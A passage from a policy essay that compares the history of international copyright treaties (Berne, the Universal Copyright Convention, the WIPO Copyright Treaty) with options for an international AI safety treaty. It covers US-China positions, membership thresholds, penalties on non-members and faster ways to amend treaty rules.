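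The convention needed 12 states to enter into force, at least four of them from outside Berne, so it could not become a second agreement among the same countries. The United States and several Berne members had joined by the time it took effect in 1955. *Copyright, International* lists France, West Germany and Japan among the Berne members that eventually belonged to both. For the United States to join, Congress had to change American law slightly, and it exempted most authors from other member countries from the printing requirement.

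The United States took another 34 years to join Berne. In 1976 Congress adopted a term of life plus 50 years and loosened the formalities. It also scheduled the rest of the printing requirement to end in 1982, but later extended it to 1986 over President Reagan's veto. By the late 1980s, American officials were demanding stronger copyright laws from other countries while the United States was still outside the main copyright treaty. It joined on 1 March 1989.

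The Universal Copyright Convention gradually brought American law closer to the Berne Convention. It also gave American exporters much of the protection they wanted without Berne membership, which may have delayed the United States in joining.

### The Soviet Union, China and Russia

Soviet publishers translated foreign books without permission and paid the authors only when they chose to. In the late 1950s, Arthur Conan Doyle's estate sued for royalties in a Soviet court and lost.

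The Soviet Union joined the Universal Copyright Convention in May 1973, partly because it wanted Western trade and technology. The United States had offered lower tariffs in a trade agreement signed in October 1972, and had not threatened to raise them. The Soviet government also had domestic reasons to join. Membership could earn foreign currency from Soviet works, and many people in the West feared that the government would seize dissidents' copyrights to block publication abroad. In 1976 Congress barred American courts from recognizing most such seizures. The Soviet Union limited its obligations by joining under the original text just before stricter terms took effect, and it did not have to protect older foreign works.

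China is a clearer case of pressure, though it also had its own reasons to protect copyright. It promised to protect American copyrights in a trade agreement of 1979, before it had a copyright law. Meng recounts that officials went through more than 20 drafts before the law took effect in June 1991. They wanted to restore the standing of writers and scholars and to attract foreign investment. In January 1992, facing American tariffs on $1.5 billion of exports, China agreed to join Berne, and it joined that October.

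The dates suggest that China would have had some copyright law without the tariff threat, but that the threat determined when it joined Berne and how well it protected foreign works. In September 1992 the government issued rules that protected foreign works at the treaty level even where Chinese works got less, which a government acting only for its own authors is unlikely to have done. Enforcement depended more on local interests and remained weak. Chinese officials defended book piracy by saying that people were too poor to buy Western books, much as the Senate committee had defended cheap reprints in 1873.

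Russia took over the Soviet Union's membership of the Universal Copyright Convention and joined Berne in March 1995. It had promised to do so in a trade agreement with the United States that took effect in 1992. Russia also needed a copyright law for a market economy, in which private publishers and film companies had rights to sell, and it adopted one in 1993. Like the Soviet Union, it at first refused to protect older foreign works, and gave way only while negotiating to enter the WTO.

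In all three cases, outside pressure or the prospect of trade helps explain when the country joined, and domestic interests help explain how much it did afterward. Nobody could put similar pressure on the United States, which had a large market of its own and joined when its exporters wanted it to.

### Where the United States and China stand on AI

The country with the strongest AI developers is again the most opposed to common rules. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control.

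Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on AI safety, but without details, it is unclear what the "guardrails" require. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

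China has founded the international body it had proposed, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia among the founders and reports that the organization is outside the UN system. Xi promised 5,000 places in AI training for developing countries over five years. The organization's stated aims of making AI beneficial, safe and fair do not commit developers to anything specific.

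The organization's appeal is still easy to understand, because it gives many governments a seat. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the opening that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", a view many governments share.

The countries that exported the most copyrighted work wanted common rules, and the importers held out. Limits on AI would instead hurt the leader, the United States, most and might give China time to catch up, so China gives up less by calling for cooperation than the United States would. The United States could test how serious China is by proposing something that would burden both countries, such as mutual inspection of data centers.

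AI100 is a Stanford University research project that reports about every five years. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), its November report finds that declarations from AI summits have no legal force and that rules will be possible only if the United States and China cooperate. The report criticizes both countries for treating AI as a race they must win.

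### Why one absence can matter so much

If a country stays out of a copyright treaty, or joins but has weak copyright law, foreign authors lose only their income from that country, so the treaty is still worth having.

An AI agreement can be more fragile than the Berne Convention was when a country stays out. Suppose nine countries agree to delay a dangerous kind of AI model for two years, but a tenth refuses and has a developer six months behind the leaders. If that developer keeps going, the dangerous model arrives after six months. The members have gained a quarter of the delay they wanted and lost their lead. Their own developers would expect this and press their governments to withdraw, perhaps before the six months were up. Belgian publishers had no comparable reason to make Belgium leave Berne when American firms went on reprinting European novels after 1886.

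A country with no advanced chips can stay out of an AI agreement for years without much effect. One with large data centers but no leading developer is a greater concern, because foreign developers could move there to avoid the rules. Negotiators should therefore focus more on which countries join than on how many.

### Starting with a small club

The Berne Convention began with ten states and grew to include nearly every country. Trager and colleagues suggest that a few major states could likewise found their proposed International AI Organization. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor smaller ones, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using most existing AI.

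A hundred H100 chips could reach that limit in about ten months, so a small hidden data center could break the ban. This explains why the draft would monitor groups of as few as 16 chips. It also means the club would have to control chips almost everywhere soon after it began.

The obvious objection to such a club is that neither leading country is likely to join soon, and the draft concedes that the political will does not exist yet. It is meant to show what a sufficient agreement would look like, which is useful if an accident or a rapid advance changes governments' minds. But having a plan ready does not reduce the danger in the meantime.

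Other countries could start without the United States and China. A group such as the European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan would control few leading developers, so delaying training would achieve little and hurt its members a lot. It would make more sense for members to accept duties that are worthwhile even if others refuse them, such as reporting incidents to one another, protecting model weights from theft, agreeing on common tests and trying out inspection methods. The United States or China could later join a working system instead of negotiating a new one.

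The history of first publication suggests that a club should keep its benefits for members, whoever founds it. American publishers could get Berne Convention protection through a small Toronto edition while the United States stayed out. Similarly, if a company from a non-member country could rent restricted chips through a subsidiary in a member country, its government would have less reason to join.

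A club also risks looking like a cartel, particularly to the countries that have just joined China's new organization. But many states belonged to both the Universal Copyright Convention and the Berne Convention, which suggests that rival organizations need not divide the world into two camps. Brazil or Indonesia could take part in Chinese training programs and still accept stricter safety duties elsewhere, as long as neither side made them choose.

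### Waiting until the important states join

A treaty can keep its members from having to act alone if it enters into force only after certain states have joined. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications, so it could take effect without any country that has a leading AI developer.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until all 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors ratify it, which gives each of them a veto. The United States, China, India and several others have not ratified it, so it has never entered into force. Its monitoring stations operate anyway, and only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, so the treaty's defenders argue that it has worked. States would be less willing to rely on an AI treaty that was not yet binding, because nothing can detect an AI training run the way earthquake sensors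 can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent.

A threshold based on shares is more flexible. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 states, including countries responsible for 55% of the industrialized world's emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 even though the United States refused to join. But that refusal made Russia's ratification essential, and Russia used its position to win European support for its entry into the WTO.

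An AI treaty could take effect once countries with a set share of the world's advanced computing power had joined. Suppose country A has 60% of it, country B has 25% and all others together have 15%. A threshold of 80% could not be met without both A and B, while one of 70% would let the treaty start without B if enough of the others joined. By setting the threshold, negotiators would decide which countries the treaty could start without, and they would need reliable chip counts to measure each country's share.

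A treaty would probably work best if different duties took effect under different conditions. Reporting and security rules could bind members at once, because these rules help even if other countries stay out. A limit on training could wait until both the United States and China had accepted it, so that neither would have to stop first.

### Penalties for those outside

A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted it, but its members can agree to withhold benefits from that state, as members of the Berne Convention did in 1914. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 on protecting the ozone layer did this more effectively. Its members agreed to stop trading the harmful chemicals with non-members, and in 1990 they added a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade ban worked because members made most of the chemicals, and the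 fund gave poorer countries another reason to join. An AI treaty could similarly use import bans and chip restrictions against non-members and guarantee access to computing power for countries that join.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft goes much further and would allow members, as a last resort, to use force to stop any state, even a non-member, from building superintelligence. Its supporters can argue that if the technology could kill everyone, letting a holdout finish it would be worse than a limited strike.

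The objections to using force are serious. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and a treaty among some states cannot change that for the others. Evidence of a secret project could be wrong. An attack on a nuclear power could start the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. The threat would be credible only against weaker states, and for most of them, cutting off the supply of chips early would be safer and probably sufficient.

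Force or trade penalties probably wouldn't bring in the United States or China. As with American copyright in 1891, much would depend on winning over domestic groups that could block an agreement. American developers might accept limits if Chinese competitors faced the same ones, and chipmakers might accept a registry if it let them sell to more countries. The printing requirement shows the risk of such bargains, since it was still causing trouble long after typesetters had lost their influence. Any concession in an AI law should therefore have an end date from the start. Congress didn't set one for the printing requirement until 1976, and the requirement expired ten years later.

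## Changing the rules when technology changes

Congress could have ended the printing requirement at any time by an ordinary vote. Changing a treaty takes the agreement of many governments, and those that benefit from an old rule can often block a new one. The Berne Convention's members last changed its copyright rules in 1971, ten years before IBM sold its first personal computer.

### How members revise the Berne Convention

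To revise the Berne Convention, member countries send delegates to a conference. Under the text that WIPO publishes, any change to the copyright rules needs a unanimous vote. One vote against defeats a change, but an absence or abstention does not. KEI's *The Berne Convention revisions for limitations and exceptions to copyright* (2012) recounts that until 1967 the rule was stricter and required every member's consent. In 1948 the Berne Union's staff had proposed allowing changes with five-sixths of the votes, but they withdrew the proposal after Czechoslovakia, Poland and Hungary defended unanimity.

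After the conference votes, each government decides separately whether to ratify the new text and be bound by it. Until it does, an older text governs its relations with the other members. New Zealand, for example, accepted the 1971 text of the Berne copyright convention only in 2019. Before that, its obligations under Berne came from the 1928 text, although TRIPS already required it to follow most of the newer rules.

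The 1971 revision also depended on the United States, which was not a member. Its copyright rules could take effect only after France, Spain, Britain and the United States had accepted a revised version of the Universal Copyright Convention, which took until 1974.

Members can change administrative rules more easily. Most of these changes need three-quarters of the votes, and once three-quarters of the members have accepted a change, it binds them all unless it raises their financial obligations. In 1979, members used this procedure to schedule the union's regular assembly every two years instead of every three. They cannot use it to change the length of copyright.

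| Revision | Years since the previous text |
|---|---|
| Paris, 1896 | 10 |
| Berlin, 1908 | 12 |
| Berne, 1914 (the protocol on outside countries) | 6 |
| Rome, 1928 | 14 |
| Brussels, 1948 | 20 |
| Stockholm, 1967 | 19 |
| Paris, 1971 | 4 |
| None by 2026 | 55 |

KEI attributes the long gap since 1971 to the bitter disputes of 1967 and 1971 over easier terms for developing countries. Publishers in rich countries had reason to fear that a new conference would reopen those disputes, and developing countries that it would bring demands for stronger rights. After 1986 the exporting countries could also pursue stronger rights in the trade talks.

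The union's growth made unanimity harder too. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of voting against a proposal, whatever the others do. The proposal would pass about 90% of the time with ten members, as in 1886, and about 16% of the time with today's 181. Real governments vote in groups and sometimes agree to abstain, so the actual odds are different, but each new member can still block a proposal.

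### A new treaty for the internet

A clause in the Berne Convention lets willing members make side agreements that go further than the convention, without having to revise it. Members used this clause to adapt copyright rules to the internet in the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996.

Berne's rules on broadcasting were written for stations that send the same program to everyone at once, but visitors to a website can play the same song at different times. The WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 gives authors control over offering works that people can reach "from a place and at a time individually chosen by them". A company that only supplies the cables does not infringe this right. Members must also act against people who break digital locks or remove electronic information identifying a work and its owner. A statement attached to the treaty confirms that storing a work in digital form counts as copying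 it. Delegates dropped a draft article on temporary copies, such as those a computer makes in its memory while displaying a page, because they could not agree on it.

WIPO's experts began work in November 1991, a few months after the World Wide Web opened to the public. Delegates adopted the WIPO Copyright Treaty on 20 December 1996. It needed 30 ratifications and took effect on 6 March 2002, more than ten years after the work began. By then Napster, a service for swapping music files, had opened, attracted tens of millions of users and shut down under an American court order. Britain, France, Germany and the European Union became parties to the treaty only in 2010.

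Several governments used the text as a model before it bound them, which reduced the harm from the delay. The United States passed its law on digital locks in 1998, and the European Union adopted similar rules in 2001. An AI treaty could have the same early influence on governments that already want to act.

A separate treaty cannot bind Berne members that do not join it, and dozens have never joined this one. According to *Floors and Ceilings in International Copyright Treaties*, it also cannot override Berne's few ceilings on protection, such as its exclusion of news of the day.

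### Training AI on copyrighted works

Neither Berne nor the 1996 treaty mentions AI. To train a language model, a developer copies enormous numbers of books, articles and web pages, and this copying normally requires permission unless a national exception applies. Suppose a novelist posts a chapter online with a machine-readable notice that forbids AI training, and a company wants to train a commercial model on it.

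In Japan the company can generally go ahead. Since 2019 Japanese law has let anyone copy works for data analysis, including for profit, as long as they aren't copying them to enjoy what the author expressed. The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Official guidance from 2024 gives an example of such harm: copying a database that its owner sells for use in data analysis. The guidance also warns against training a model to reproduce the creative expression in particular works.

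In the European Union, a 2019 directive allows commercial data mining of works that a company can lawfully access, unless the owners have reserved their rights. Universities and other research organizations may mine such works for scientific research even if the owner objects. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations, and the Commission can now enforce that duty. Courts still have to decide what the directive's exception for commercial mining covers. In November 2025, a Munich court held that it did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorized and could reproduce.

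In the United States, the answer depends on fair use, a flexible doctrine under which judges weigh factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training in the same week of June 2025. One held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled that case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The other judge ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence, but he thought training without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing books. Congress has not passed a law on training and the Supreme Court has not ruled on it, so both the novelist and the company would risk losing in court.

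#### Whether the three-step test settles the matter

The three-step test applies to all these exceptions, but it does not clearly permit or forbid any of them. Its first step allows exceptions only in "certain special cases". Japan's exception may fail this step because it covers every kind of work and company, and the WTO panel on music in bars rejected the American exemption for being too broad. Japan could reply that its exception is limited to one purpose.

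The second step, on normal exploitation, is partly circular. Some news publishers already sell licenses for AI training, so copying without a license seems to take away a normal source of income. But developers buy these licenses partly because they fear losing in court. If the law clearly allowed training without a license, fewer developers would buy them, and licensing would look less normal.

The European approach fits this step better, because an owner who wants to sell licenses can reserve that right. However, some scholars object that making authors post a notice to keep their rights is a formality, and Berne has banned formalities for foreign works since 1908.

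A WTO panel could settle some of this, but by 2017 KEI had found only one WTO case about a copyright exception, which concerned music played in bars. The panel in that case refused to treat the small exceptions that Berne tacitly allows as fixed as they stood in 1967. The statements attached to the 1996 treaty also let members create new exceptions suited to digital networks. Both points support some exception for AI training, but they don't establish how broad it could be.

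The test's open wording has let it last. Delegates wrote it in 1967, when photocopying was a new worry, and courts can apply it to AI without a new conference. But the open wording also means that the same training can be lawful in Japan and unlawful in France. Because copyright is territorial, a developer can copy works where the law is most favorable and then sell the model elsewhere. In 2025 the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim in London over Stability AI's use of its pictures for training, because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

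An AI safety treaty that required only "reasonable" testing would still apply as the technology changed, but developers could move to whichever country interpreted that word most loosely.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have tried to agree by consensus on rules for autonomous weapons, a use of AI in which weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, have discussed them for more than ten years. UN Secretary-General Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026, and the members held a review conference in Geneva that November.

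Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing laws of war already covered these weapons and objected to the procedure.

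Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the account is unusually detailed. On Friday afternoon the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol". Supporters then accepted a mix of binding and non-binding elements, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

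The members agreed that an expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They did not decide whether it would be binding or what it would forbid. The group's previous mandate, reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), gave it ten days of meetings a year. On the same schedule, it would have 20 meeting days to finish the instrument.

The Swiss chair called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Brazil's ambassador complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The critics have the better case, because Russia and the United States gave up almost nothing and can block the result again in 2028. In the chair's defence, both countries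 are still taking part, and rules they rejected would not cover some of the most important makers of these weapons.

The majority could instead write a treaty elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines after the same convention produced only weak limits in 1996. They adopted a full ban in September 1997, and it took effect in March 1999. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several countries near Russia have since left. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes this as a choice between wide membership and strict rules. It mentions a proposal to split the rules on military AI into several smaller treaties, for example on testing and on liability, so that powerful states could join at least some of them.

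### Faster ways to change a treaty

#### Numbers in an annex

A treaty can keep its principles in the main text and put its numbers in an annex that members can change more easily. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer lets members speed up the phase-out of chemicals it already controls. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new schedule normally binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice.

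This works only for problems the drafters foresaw. Cihon and colleagues point out that the protocol had encouraged substitutes called HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. HFCs were not on the list, so members needed a full amendment. They adopted it in 2016, and it binds only countries that ratify it.

An AI treaty could put its compute threshold, required tests and reporting deadlines in an annex. Members could then change a threshold within months. But if the treaty covered only large training runs and the next danger came from thousands of small models working together, changing the threshold would not help.

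#### Amendments that take effect unless states object

Amendments to shipping safety rules once needed the active approval of two-thirds of the member states. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 safety convention, but none received enough approvals to take effect. The 1974 convention therefore lets most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members or from members with at least half of the world's merchant shipping. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this method to adopt a security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004.

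Aviation uses a similar method. The 36-member council of the UN aviation agency can adopt a technical standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect unless a majority of the agency's 193 member states disapprove. A country that cannot comply must report how its practice differs from the standard, so that other countries know.

A government's silence is weak evidence that it consents to a change. A small government may miss the deadline to object because nobody there has read the proposal, and its parliament may never discuss a rule that binds the country. Both systems therefore let individual states opt out. Opt-outs are tolerable in shipping and aviation because ships and planes have to stop in other countries, which can turn away those that don't meet the rules. But an AI developer can train a model entirely in a country that has opted out. An AI treaty could let members restrict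 chip deliveries to such a country until it accepted the change.

#### Decisions by a smaller body

States can also let a smaller body decide for everyone. Under the UN drug treaties, the World Health Organization's experts recommend how strictly to control a substance, and a commission of 53 governments votes on the recommendation. In December 2020 the commission voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the strictest category. The change applied to every party to the treaty, including more than a hundred that had no vote.

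Experts can act quickly and understand the technology, but few voters know who they are. In AI, many of the best-qualified people also work for, or hope to work for, the companies the rules would cover. Cihon and colleagues warn that a single powerful body may be easier for an industry to capture, because lobbyists need to influence only one institution. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring experts to publish their reasons and financial interests, and by letting a majority of governments overturn a decision.

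National courts may also refuse to enforce rule changes made under a treaty. In 2006 an American appeals court held that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members on the use of a pesticide was not law it could enforce. The judges worried about letting an international body make American law after the Senate had approved the treaty. For an AI treaty, Congress would need to state in advance which later changes American regulators must carry out.

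### How fast the subject moves

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to outside estimates. In 2026 David Sacks put the leading models at about 100 times the European threshold, or 10²⁷ operations. Both figures are rough, but they imply a fiftyfold increase in about three and a half years, or a doubling every seven or eight months. The table applies a doubling time of seven and a half months to four treaty procedures. The length of the Uruguay Round comes from Cihon and colleagues.

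| Procedure | Time | Growth in training compute at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping security code, from adoption to effect | 19 months | 6 times |
| Geneva weapons talks, to the end of 2028 | 25 months | 10 times |
| WIPO Copyright Treaty, from adoption to effect | 62 months | 300 times |
| Uruguay Round, from start to agreement | 91 months | 4,500 times |

Money and electricity would probably run short before compute reached the larger numbers, so those numbers are not forecasts. But training methods are improving too, so measuring compute alone understates the change.

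Laws can quickly fall behind new dangers. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and less than two years later a break-in at Hugging Face may have fallen outside the Act's requirement to report serious incidents. A treaty with the same gap could take years to amend.

Even 19 months is too long when a new ability makes an existing threshold unsafe. An AI treaty could let an expert committee lower the threshold or require a new test immediately. The measure would lapse after six months unless two-thirds of the treaty's members confirmed it. At the rate in the table, training compute would grow by about 70% in those six months. Developers would lobby against each renewal, but governments would find it easier to accept a measure that needs their consent to continue.

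New inspection powers and heavier penalties under the treaty should still require ratification, even if that takes years. A government that has agreed to let inspectors into its data centers needs to know that a committee cannot extend their access to its military laboratories.
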